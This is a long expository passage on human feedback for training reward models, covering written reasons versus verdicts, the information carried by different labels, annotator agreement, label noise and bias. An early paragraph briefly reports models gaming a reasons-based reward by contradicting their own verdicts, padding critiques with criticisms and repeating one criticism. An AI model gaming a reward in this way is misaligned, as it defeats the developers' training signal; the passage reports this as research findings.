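Better reasons also helped the language model trained with the reward model. The researchers trained a language model with each version of the larger reward model and tested both on Arena Hard. The creative writing score rose from 62.0 with the verdict-only reward model to 69.1 with the one also trained on written reasons, well beyond the uncertainty of about two points. The score on hard prompts rose from 19.1 to 21.2, which could be chance.

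A reward for reasons also needs to depend on the verdict. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues used a related reward, which at first depended only on how many of the points made by humans the model found. The model learned to list as many criticisms as possible. They then also penalised criticisms that matched no human point, but after long training the model repeated the same criticism. They had to instruct the language model that compared the reasons to look for repetition.

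### How much of the gain is human information

Both versions of Wang, Liu and colleagues' models write reasons before the verdict, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gains of 2 to 9 points. But using human reasons also turns a yes-or-no reward into a graded one. If all eight judgments on the summer question pick A, a verdict-only reward gives each of them 1, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the pair. A reward for reasons still gives careful judgments a higher score than careless ones. Any sensible graded reward might therefore produce some of the gain. Testing this would require a third version, trained with a graded reward based on a language model's reasons.

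Some direct evidence suggests that people's comments contain points that language models miss. Wang, Wang and colleagues marked 49 critiques by hand as sound or flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 45 of the marks when it compared each critique's main points with a human comment, but with only 36 when it judged the critique directly. The cheaper GPT-5 mini agreed with 42 and 24, respectively.

In training, however, their gain was modest. They used about 164,000 pairs, of which some 36,000 had human comments, and rewarded right verdicts more if the reasons matched the comments. A second model learned to predict this extra reward for the other pairs. Without the extra reward, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 61.6% on the seven tests, and with it 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8%, but that isn't the average of the seven scores it lists.)

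Li and colleagues repeated several of these methods with 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had human comments. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests, six of which Wang, Wang and colleagues also used.

| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the 12,000 comments | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
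| Wang, Liu and colleagues' method, on the 12,000 pairs with comments | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues' method | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitation did worst, but it used only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs. The method in the fourth row also used only 12,000 and came close to verdict-only training on all 60,000. If the comments were responsible, they would greatly reduce the amount of data needed, but verdict-only training on the same 12,000 pairs might have done as well. The method in the fifth row used all the pairs and gained almost nothing.

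Li and colleagues' own method, EnGRICH, gained about three points. It trains a helper model to predict which points a good critique of a given pair should cover, using rubrics that a stronger language model, Qwen3.7-Max, derived from the human comments. A second helper marks each point as covered, missing or misstated. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the three counts, a judgment with the right verdict earns a bonus proportional to

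$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that covers one point, misses one and misstates one scores 0.4. If every judgment in a group is wrong, the model receives the list of points for one of them and tries again, without being told the right verdict. The helper that writes the points also keeps training on pairs without comments, where it gets a higher reward for points that favour judgments with the right verdict.

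The researchers removed parts of the method to see where the gain came from. Without the bonus, Gemma's average fell from 70.3% to 68.2%, and the share of its right verdicts that rested on unreliable reasons rose from 17% to 26%. When the researchers used the bonus and the second tries only on pairs with human comments, the average was 67.4%, the same as with verdicts alone. It was 66.7% when the helper stopped learning after it was trained on the comments.

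The comments therefore did not improve accuracy when they affected only the pairs that people had commented on. Mixing two kinds of reward may itself have done harm. Wang, Wang and colleagues also found that rewarding reasons on half the pairs and only verdicts on the other half worked less well than rewarding only verdicts on every pair.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of human information with similar computation when they varied the number of comments. They used comments on none, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 of the pairs and kept all 60,000 verdicts. Accuracy and critique quality both rose with the number of comments. However, more comments also meant more rubrics from Qwen3.7-Max, so some of the information may have come from that model instead of the annotators. Testing rubrics that the model wrote without seeing any comments would have settled the question.

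Written reasons look most useful for teaching a model what to check, so that it can make the same checks on pairs without comments. There is stronger evidence that reasons improve the model's critiques than that they improve its verdicts.

### Reasons as a check on the label

Asking annotators for written reasons may improve their labels even if no model trains on the text. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that annotators who have to justify a choice weigh the answers more carefully. Developers can also use the reasons to catch mistakes. If an annotator marks B as better but writes that B is wrong about July and A is right about everything, the annotator probably clicked the wrong answer.

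Wang, Liu and colleagues filtered their test data in a similar way. They split the comments into points and kept only examples with three to seven points, because longer and shorter lists often came from poor feedback. For a separate set on creative writing, they had three annotators label each of 350 examples and kept the 207 on which the annotators agreed.

A filter that produces cleaner test data may not improve a reward model. A developer could test this by asking half the annotators for reasons, discarding the text, and training one reward model on each half's verdicts. Since neither model would be trained on the written reasons, any difference between them would come from more careful labelling.

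## How much information each kind of label carries

The HelpSteer3 annotators chose among six grades and then wrote a sentence or two of explanation. Comparing labels like these with a plain choice requires a common unit, and information theory provides one. The entropy of a label is the uncertainty, in bits, about which value a person will give:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of labels with value *k*. Entropy is highest when all *K* values are equally common. It then equals log₂ *K*, the most information a label can carry.

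| Label | Possible values | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of six grades | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| One of eight rejection reasons | 8 | 3 bits |
| Ratings of one answer on five criteria, each from 1 to 5 | 3,125 | 11.6 bits |
| Written reason of 215 characters | Practically unlimited | Roughly 200 bits in ordinary English |

The last row combines the average length of the explanations that Wang and colleagues collected for HelpSteer3 with Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that English text carries about one bit per letter.

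Many yes-or-no labels carry much less than the maximum of one bit. If people accept 90% of a proposing model's answers, each verdict carries an average of 0.47 bits, because most verdicts are predictable. In an extreme case, users of Meta's chatbot left hearts on only 0.1% of messages, so it takes nearly 90 messages to collect one bit.

A high ceiling doesn't make a label useful either, because some of those 200 bits can go to differences that don't matter for training, such as whether an annotator writes "clearer" or "easier to follow". A more useful measure is mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about some target that the label removes. It can't exceed the entropy of either the label or the target. If the target is which of two answers is better, even a page of comments gives at most one bit of information about it.

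### What noise removes

A label with errors gives less than its entropy. Suppose that two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, that each is right with the same probability *q* on every pair, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73, \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2 \times 0.73 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.84$$

If A and B are equally likely to be the better answer, one label then removes

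$$1 - H(0.84) \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

of uncertainty about the true preference. An error rate of 16% therefore costs nearly two thirds of the information. A second label on the same pair raises the total to 0.57 bits and a third to 0.71, because later labels mostly repeat what the first one gave. Three labels on three different pairs would give 1.09 bits. A developer who wants the most information from a fixed number of labels should therefore spread them over new pairs, unless the repeats also serve to catch careless annotators.

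The 84% depends on the assumption that every pair is equally hard. If annotators are instead always right on 46% of pairs and guess on the rest, they still agree 73% of the time, but each is right only 73% of the time, and a label gives 0.16 bits. Marking the guesses would raise the average to 0.46 bits, because the developer could trust the other labels completely. Grades can help identify the guesses. An annotator who marks a hard pair "slightly better" and an easy one "much better" gives more information about which answer is better, as well as about the size of the difference.

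Agreement also can't reveal errors that annotators share, such as missing the July mistake in answer B.

Training can still work with very noisy labels if there are enough of them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which noise generated from the Bradley–Terry model reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. A label with that error rate carries only about 0.08 bits, or somewhat more for a learner that can tell which pairs are close. The results followed the same mathematical trend as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The researchers suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend shows clearly.

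### A verdict with a reason

An annotator who rejects an answer and picks a reason from a list gives two labels at once. The reason exists only if the answer fails, so its entropy counts only for the share of answers that people reject:

$$H(\text{verdict and reason}) = H(\text{verdict}) + P(\text{reject}) \times H(\text{reason})$$

If people reject half the answers and use eight reasons equally often, the average total is 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 bits per answer. This total depends heavily on the rejection rate.

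| Share of answers rejected | Verdict | Added by the reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.44 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.50 bits | 2.50 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 2.70 bits | 3.17 bits |

Reasons for rejection add the most information when the proposing model is still poor. As the model improves, rejections become rare and the average label carries less information, although a rejection can be as informative as before.

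Labels also carry less information when annotators choose some reasons from the list more often than others. If they give *factual error* for 65% of rejections and each of the other seven reasons for 5%, the entropy of the reason is 1.9 bits, compared with 3 bits if they used all eight equally.

Annotators' mistakes further reduce the information in a label. Suppose the eight true reasons are equally common, but annotators pick the right one only 70% of the time and otherwise pick evenly among the other seven. A reason then gives 1.3 bits about the true fault. With half the answers rejected and no errors in the verdicts, the total drops from 2.5 bits to 1.6, which is still more than the 1 bit from a verdict alone.

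Adding categories raises the maximum information a label can carry without necessarily adding any. If a designer split each of the eight reasons into two synonyms, such as *unclear* and *confusing*, and annotators picked between them at random, the entropy of the reason would rise from 3 bits to 4, but the label would still carry only 3 bits of information about the fault.

### Grades and the size of the gap

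A graded preference has a different target, which is the gap Δ between two answers' scores. Since the gap can take any value, Fisher information is easier to work with than bits. It measures how quickly the probabilities of the possible labels change as the gap changes:

$$I(\Delta) = \sum_k \frac{1}{P_k}\left(\frac{dP_k}{d\Delta}\right)^2$$

With *n* labels on a pair, the best estimate has a typical error of about 1/√(*nI*), where *I* is the Fisher information per label. Doubling *I* therefore reduces the error as much as doubling the number of labels.

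Under the Bradley–Terry model, a yes-or-no label carries Fisher information σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) about Δ, the gap in reward between the two answers. This is 0.25 when the rewards are equal and shrinks as the gap grows, because nearly everyone gives the same label when the gap is large.

For grades, take the ordered logit model from the ordinal loss, in which thresholds ζ divide people's impressions of the gap into grades. Let *F*ₖ = σ(ζₖ − Δ) be the probability of grade *k* or a lower one, so that *P*ₖ = *F*ₖ − *F*ₖ₋₁. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), and therefore

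$$\frac{dP_k}{d\Delta} = -P_k\,(1 - F_k - F_{k-1}), \qquad I(\Delta) = \sum_k P_k\,(1 - F_k - F_{k-1})^2 = \frac{1 - \sum_k P_k^3}{3}$$

The last step holds because the *P*ₖ divide the range from 0 to 1 into adjoining pieces. With thresholds at ±1 and ±3, two equal answers receive the five grades with probabilities of 5%, 22%, 46%, 22% and 5%. The cubes of these probabilities sum to 0.12, so the Fisher information is 0.88/3, or 0.29.

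| Gap between the answers | People who prefer A | Yes or no | Five grades | Yes-or-no labels that one grade is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.293 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.296 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.290 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.273 | 6.0 |

Grades help most when one answer is clearly better. At a gap of 2, a hundred yes-or-no labels give a typical error of 0.31, and a hundred grades give 0.19. Very long scales add little. By the formula, the Fisher information would be only ⅓ even if annotators could report their exact impression, and five grades already reach 88% of that when the two answers are equally good.

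The placement of the thresholds also matters. If annotators can choose only "A is better", "the same" or "B is better", and call everything between −3 and 3 the same, the Fisher information for equal answers is 0.09, about a third of what a forced choice gives. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by offering no tie. Adding a threshold at zero, which turns the five grades into six, raises the information for equal answers from 0.29 to 0.32.

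All of this assumes that people are no noisier when they grade than when they choose. If grading makes their impressions about 10% noisier, it loses its advantage for equal answers. At a gap of 2, noise would have to rise by about 70% to cancel the advantage.

Grades therefore add most on pairs whose ranking is already clear, but they can also improve the ranking of closer pairs, because a reward model applies what it learns from one pair to others. Suppose each factual error lowers an answer's score by half a point, and a developer wants to estimate that penalty. The Fisher information about the penalty is the information about the gap multiplied by the square of the number of errors by which the answers differ. For answers that differ by one error, this is 0.24 with a yes-or-no label and 0.29 with a grade. For answers that differ by four errors, it is 1.7 with a label and 4.6 with a grade.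 Grading a pair that differs by four errors therefore helps rank pairs that differ by one, provided that the same penalty applies to both.

Liu and colleagues' simulated grades were far more informative than those in the table. For a pair where 90% of people would prefer A, their five-grade procedure produced a label of 0.8 half the time and 1 the other half. That label has a variance of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for a yes-or-no label, so one grade estimates the 90% as precisely as nine yes-or-no labels. Under the ordered logit model above, one grade would match about three. Real grades may therefore improve RewardBench scores by less than the three to four points gained with simulated grades.

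### What the HelpSteer3 labels contain

The calculations so far use invented error rates and thresholds. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* estimates the information in real labels, using the individual verdicts, grades and comments in HelpSteer3. The target is the majority's choice between two answers. The researchers train a logistic regression to predict it and measure how much the prediction improves with each kind of feedback:

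$$\text{information} = H(\text{majority's choice}) - \text{average log loss of the prediction, in bits}$$

The first prediction uses only one annotator's verdict. The second adds the grade, and the third also adds the comment, which a small language model has converted into 384 numbers. Each prediction is tested on annotations left out of the training. The verdict held most of the information, and the grade and comment added only a little.

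This result is less surprising than it looks, because each verdict is one of the votes that make up the majority. If three annotators flipped coins, each flip would still match the majority 75% of the time. By this method, each flip would carry 0.19 bits, even though it contains no information about the answers.

Wang and colleagues' filter strengthens the effect. It is the same one they used for HelpSteer2-Preference, so the three grades kept for each pair were never more than two points apart. Annotators could not choose a tie, so those whose grades were kept could disagree about the winner only if some marked A "slightly better" and others marked B "slightly better". Any of them who marked an answer "better" or "much better" always agreed with the majority. Predicting the other annotators' choice would remove the overlap between label and target, but not the effect of the filter.

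The method also favours simple labels. A logistic regression can use everything in a yes-or-no verdict, but it may miss much of a comment's content once a small model has compressed it into 384 numbers. The researchers argue that using the same estimator for every kind of feedback preserves their ranking by information. That would be true if the estimator missed the same share of each kind, but it misses almost nothing in a verdict and an unknown amount in a comment.

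Comments were much more informative about the strength of the preference. Given the winner, they provided 0.892 bits about whether the annotator had chosen "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Shuffling the comments among annotators reduced this to about zero, so the link is real. But Wang and colleagues had told annotators to begin each explanation by stating the grade in words. In the samples on NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* page, all six explanations open with a phrase such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". The logistic regression may simply have used that opening to predict the grade.

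The opening sentence also provides a useful test of the estimator. The three strengths can carry up to 1.58 bits, and a reader could recover nearly all of that from the first few words. If annotators used the three about equally often, the estimator detected little more than half of this plainly stated information. It could easily have missed subtler points, such as a false claim about July. Repeating the analysis without the first sentence of each comment would show how much the rest contributes.

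The figure for the whole dataset is also higher than the figures for its parts, which range from 0.716 bits for code to 0.861 for general prompts. More training data may have helped. Another possible cause is that the multilingual prompts and the rest had annotators from different companies, and those who graded the multilingual prompts were milder. A comment that reveals the type of prompt would then help predict the grade without explaining it.

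Two other claims about comments in the survey have weak support. The first is that comments help explain why annotators disagree, but the researchers predicted disagreement from the text of the answers alone. The second is that comments point from the worse answer towards the better one. To test this, the researchers subtracted the numerical form of the worse answer's comment from that of the better answer's comment, did the same for the answers themselves, and measured how closely the two differences matched in direction. The average similarity was 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. Reversing both subtractions would give the same similarity, so the result doesn't depend on which answer people preferred and shows only that a comment tends to resemble the answer it is about.

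According to the survey, the value of feedback depends on its purpose. A yes-or-no label may be enough to infer a general preference, but finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning requires more detailed feedback.

### Finding and correcting a mistake

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyse a learner with that second purpose. The learner tries an answer, receives feedback in words, and tries again, but never sees the reward its answers earn. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which describes the task completely, including the reward for every answer. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

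- The true hypothesis is in the set, and the learner can work out from any hypothesis what reward an answer would earn.
- The learner can check how far a piece of feedback contradicts a hypothesis.
- Feedback may be noisy, but on average no hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

The difficulty of the task depends on the transfer eluder dimension, *d*. This is the length of the longest series of answers in which, for each new answer, two hypotheses fit the feedback on all the earlier answers but predict clearly different rewards for the new one. Informative feedback rules out hypotheses quickly, which makes *d* small.

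Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses that fit the feedback badly. If one answer is best under every remaining hypothesis, it gives that answer. Otherwise, it picks the answer with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts. They prove that the total reward it loses over *T* attempts, compared with always giving the best answer, grows no faster than

$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}$$

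apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors, where *N* is roughly the number of hypotheses that differ in a way the feedback could reveal. Since *T*^¾ grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. They also prove that if hypotheses with different rewards always lead to detectably different feedback, then *d* is no larger than it would be for a learner that saw only the rewards.

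Their main example is a solution with *L* steps, where each step has |*S*| options and only one complete sequence earns a reward. With ten options and five steps, it works like a lock with five dials and ten digits on each. The table gives the size of *d* without constants, and how many bits the feedback on the first guess would give if all 100,000 combinations were equally likely.

| Feedback | Growth of *d* | With \|*S*\| = 10 and *L* = 5 | Bits from the first guess |
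|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | \|*S*\|^*L* | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Position of the first wrong step | \|*S*\| × *L* | 50 | 0.52 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | *L* | 5 | 3.7 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 | 16.6 |

A learner trying to open a lock with five ten-digit dials needs about 50,000 attempts on average if it is told only whether each combination is right. If it is told which dial is the first wrong one, it can solve the dials one at a time, trying at most ten digits on each. With a correction, it doesn't have to search for the digit, so each attempt fixes at least one dial.

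A second example is closer to criterion ratings. There are about a million possible strings of 20 yes-or-no choices, and a learner told only whether the whole string is right may have to try nearly all of them. If the feedback marks each position as right or wrong, the learner can work out the whole string from its first attempt.

Both examples start with a learner that has no prior information, which greatly increases the advantage of detailed feedback. Suppose instead that a language model already gets each of the five steps right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem on 33% of attempts, and a verdict carries 0.91 bits. The position of the first mistake carries 2.4 bits, or 2.7 times as much, compared with about 2,900 times as much for the learner that guessed at random. A proposing model that developers have already trained to write good answers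 is usually closer to the 80% case.

The second assumption is also demanding, because the learner has to understand the feedback. Xu and colleagues show that small errors in checking hypotheses add a loss to every attempt, so a consistent misreading doesn't average out. A small *d* guarantees fast learning, but learning can also be fast when *d* is large. For example, if the feedback gives the best answer but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others, *d* can be infinite even though the learner is finished after one attempt.

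A version of HELiX built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more reward than ordinary step-by-step reasoning in the games Battleship and Minesweeper. Both methods received the same feedback, so the result supports the algorithm but doesn't test whether detailed feedback is better than a yes-or-no label.

The survey and the theorem seem to disagree about the value of detail mainly because their targets differ in size. Choosing between two answers involves one bit of uncertainty. A verdict that is right 84% of the time leaves 0.64 bits, and even the best comment can't add more than that. The lock's combination involves 16.6 bits, and a verdict on the first guess reveals almost none of them. An amount of information therefore means little without a stated target. For a reward model, the target is how to score answers to prompts that weren't in its training data. A correction about the Earth's distance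 from the Sun in July may settle the summer question without making the model better at judging an answer about the tides.

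## Errors and bias in simple and detailed labels

A more detailed label gives people more chances to make mistakes. Someone who picks answer A over answer B makes one judgment. Someone who also grades the preference and rates both answers on five criteria makes twelve. If the extra judgments are mostly noise, they carry far less information than the number of options suggests. If they share a bias, collecting more of them doesn't correct it and makes the biased result look better supported.

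### How often people agree

For most prompts nobody knows the true label, so researchers measure reliability by how often two people give the same one. Some of this agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa (κ) takes out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if two people each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When people choose between two answers shown in random order, *p*ₑ is 50%, so 75% agreement gives a κ of 0.5.

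Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of their annotations, but κ, which makes this correction, was only 0.067 because they marked nearly everything as correct. Two people who each marked a random 96% of items as correct would agree on about 92% of them.

Graded labels need another version, since "slightly better" is closer to "better" than to "much worse". Quadratic κ compares squared differences between grades:

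$$\kappa_q = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between two people's grades for the same item}}{\text{average squared difference if items are matched at random}}$$

Quadratic κ tends to give higher values. If two annotators always agreed on the winner but chose among three strengths of preference at random, their grades would match only a third of the time, yet quadratic κ would be about 0.8.

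Of the datasets in the table, *AttuneBench* (2026) tests the emotional intelligence of chatbots, and *UDHRBench* (2026) grades their answers about human rights as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. For *Autorubric* (2026), a second annotation pass covered 50 synthetic items. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others. The figure for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). The κ for HH-RLHF assumes that each position wins half the time.

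| Source | Label | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AttuneBench* | Choice between two | 58% | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *AttuneBench* | Another yes-or-no judgment | 75% | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| HH-RLHF (Wu) | Choice between two | 63% | 0.26 |
| Bansal and colleagues | Choice between two, or equal | 63%, with half credit if only one side says "equal" | – |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | Six grades | – | 0.49 (quadratic) |
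| *UDHRBench* | Three grades | 82% | 0.80 (quadratic) |
| *Autorubric* | Factual accuracy, yes or no | – | 0.62 |
| *Autorubric* | Satisfaction, four grades | – | 0.78 (quadratic) |

The lowest of these figures belong to plain choices, so they don't support a general rule that detail makes labels less reliable. However, the datasets ask such different questions that the number of options may explain little of the variation. The two *UDHRBench* annotators had also written the questions themselves, and at least a third of the answers they cross-checked were clear failures.

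Agreement varies considerably between criteria. In *Autorubric*, κ ranged from 0.87 for naturalness to 0.51 for response length, where people disagreed about when an answer becomes too brief. Even factual accuracy was open to interpretation, because one annotation pass sometimes counted an omission as a factual gap and the other did not. A clearer definition could settle that kind of disagreement.

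The HelpSteer2-Preference figure of 0.49 is for the raw grades. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar grades for each pair, dropped pairs where these were more than two steps apart, and reported 0.84, which they call strong agreement. But the filter would produce most of that agreement even from random grades. With three annotators, 28% of randomly graded pairs would pass, and the grades on those pairs would have a quadratic κ of about 0.8. With five annotators, the filter can't remove any pair, because at least three must favour the same answer, and grades on the same side are never more than two steps apart. The raw figure is therefore the better guide to how reliably people grade.

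### Scoring the criteria first

A fairer test keeps the answers and annotators similar and changes only the form of the feedback. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) randomly divided 200 pairs of creative texts into two groups. Three annotators judged the first group directly. For the second, they scored five qualities, such as readability and logic, before giving an overall preference. The annotators agreed with one another more on each of the five qualities than on the direct judgments, and scoring the qualities first also raised agreement on the overall preference.

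The experiment is small, and the two groups contained different texts, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean better judgments. With the list, annotators may have checked things they would otherwise have missed, or all three may have weighed the same five qualities and ignored a sixth. Still, the result fits Wu, Hu and colleagues' finding that workers agreed more on specific errors than on overall preferences.

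Quan also found that reward models learn single qualities more easily than overall preferences. For role-play, a model trained on overall preferences ranked 56% of test pairs correctly, while models trained on single qualities ranked 80% to 86% correctly by their own labels. Combining the single-quality models raised accuracy on overall preferences to 68%. However, a language model labeled the pairs for single qualities. Quan kept only the pairs that it labeled the same way in both orders of the responses, and this filter removed many of the hard cases.

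### What random flips do

Suppose a share *P* of people prefer A, and someone then reverses each label with probability *p*. The share of labels that favour A becomes

$$P' = (1-p)P + p(1-P) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2p)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as *p* is below 50%, *P*′ stays on the same side of one half as *P*, so the majority still prefers the same answer. If every answer is compared with every other equally often, the whole ranking also stays the same, because each answer's expected number of wins shrinks toward the average by the same factor. The gaps between scores shrink, so detecting them takes more labels.

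| Labels reversed | Labels for A, if 73% of people prefer it | Best-fitting score gap | Labels needed to replace one clean label on a close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 59% | 0.37 | 6 |
| 40% | 55% | 0.18 | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested the effect of reversing labels in four public preference datasets, using language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell little until they had reversed 30% to 40% of the labels. With 30% reversed, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, and in most cases more than 90%. The models also became less confident, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50%.

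A model that keeps 90% of the best accuracy can still lose much of its advantage over guessing, which gives 50%. A fall from 70% to 63%, for example, removes about a third of that advantage. The drop in accuracy is small mainly because these models gain little from extra data. Reversing 30% of labels has roughly the same effect as shrinking the dataset to a sixth of its size, or halving it about 2.6 times. On the dataset that benefited most from size, Shen and colleagues found that each doubling added 2.4 to 4.7 points, so the reversal should lower accuracy by around 6 to 12 points there, and by less elsewhere.

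The drop in confidence isn't necessarily harmful. A model trained on less reliable labels should be less sure of its predictions, and on UltraFeedback the average mismatch between predicted and actual probabilities fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

Wu repeated the experiment on HH-RLHF with two small models. Reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average score gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Most of this fall, which Wu describes as halving the reward signal, is a change of scale that follows from the formula above. Under that formula, a gap of 3 halves when 15% of labels are wrong, and a gap of 1 halves at 24%.

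Wu also found that with 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 20% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The reversed labels favoured neither long nor short answers, so even unbiased noise can make a reward model more biased. The model apparently relied more on simple features of the text because it had less to learn from the labels.

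It also matters which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model's rankings differed from the original's on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps made them differ on only 23%. People make more mistakes on close pairs, but the test exaggerates this because Wu reversed every label in the group, while an annotator who guesses gets about half of the close pairs right.

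Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove that clear preferences make errors in a reward model less costly. They assume that the share of prompts on which the best answer's chance of winning is within *t* of one half is at most a constant times *t* to the power α/(1 − α). A larger α, between 0 and 1, means fewer close calls. The loss from choosing the answer with the highest estimated score, instead of the truly best one, is then at most

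$$\text{constant} \times (\text{average squared error of the scores})^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

Ignoring the constant, a squared error of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.1 when α is 0 and to about 0.001 as α approaches 1. A developer can't get the tighter limit just by dropping close pairs from the training data, because α describes the prompts the model will receive later.

### Noise in grades

A label that gets the strength of a preference wrong often still identifies the preferred response. For example, when Afsharrad and colleagues shifted training labels by one grade, their ordinal reward model stayed about as accurate. They call this noise systematic and present it as a model of annotators who consistently exaggerate or understate, but the direction of the shifts was random. A one-grade shift also can't turn a preference for A into one for B. At most, it turns "slightly better" into a tie or a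 tie into a slight preference, so the test preserved almost all the yes-or-no information.

In a harsher test, the researchers replaced labels with a grade chosen at random from the seven, which reverses the winner three times out of seven.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
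| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Accuracy fell gradually, much as it did in the experiments with plain choices. Afsharrad and colleagues did not train a yes-or-no model on the same damaged data, so the results don't show whether grades withstand noise better.

If all raters exaggerated, writing "better" for "slightly better", the learned thresholds would move and the scores could stay the same. Moving the thresholds couldn't correct a habit of grading friendly answers higher, because that habit changes which answers score well.

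### What estimates of noise measure

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many labels are wrong in five public datasets. It uses Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a trained model's predictions contradict it.

| Dataset | Estimated noise |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% |
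| HH-RLHF | 39.0% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit comments) | 47.8% |

The label error estimates for HelpSteer, where people rated answers, and HH-RLHF, where people compared them, measure different things, although they make HelpSteer's labels look far better. Pan and colleagues train models that score one answer at a time, and they count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs. This suggests that they treated every winner as a good answer and every loser as a bad one. If so, a good answer that lost to a better one would look like a labeling mistake.

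Even perfect comparisons would produce many such cases. Suppose the two answers in each pair are drawn at random from the same range of quality. An answer better than 60% of the others wins 60% of the time, so a model that sees only that answer will predict a win and be wrong 40% of the time. Averaged over all answers, the model's best prediction disagrees with a correct label 25% of the time. If the two answers in each pair are about equally good, this rate approaches 50%. Shen and colleagues found that HH-RLHF has many more pairs of similar answers than UltraFeedback, which would raise its estimate.

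The agreement rate also points to an error rate below 39% in HH-RLHF. If two equally reliable people make independent mistakes and agree 63% of the time, each is wrong about 25% of the time.

A low estimate of label errors doesn't prove that the labels are good either. If most annotators reward length, a model can learn to predict that, and Cleanlab will flag little. Wu describes a bug in UltraFeedback's scores. Fixing it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug by reading the data, months after release. An estimate like Pan and colleagues' can miss such an error if the error follows a pattern that a model can learn.

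### Biases and the structure of the label

A shared bias shifts the score gap between two answers, so collecting more labels doesn't remove it. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5, but B's friendly tone adds 0.9 to its score for most labellers. The gap becomes −0.4, so 60% of them pick B, and flipping some labels at random only moves that share closer to 50%. Reinforcement learning can enlarge the effect. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1 for moving away from the starting model, a gap of 0.4 in B's favour multiplies the odds of B over A by about 55.

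The evidence on whether labels favour longer answers is mixed. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between the answers people preferred and those they rejected, but Wu's reward model slightly favoured longer answers, even with the original labels. Naming accuracy as a criterion can reduce the problem, as *RLBFF* did on pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. A separate rating for verbosity lets a developer check how much length contributes to the overall verdict. But a long checklist of things to include makes the problem worse, as Mahmoud and colleagues found when rubric training made answers less concise.

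A confident tone is harder to separate from accuracy. An annotator who can't check a claim may judge it by how confident it sounds, and will then rate the confident answer as more accurate as well as prefer it overall. The bias then appears in the data as a difference in accuracy. Requiring a written reason that quotes the claim would help more, because someone else could look the claim up.

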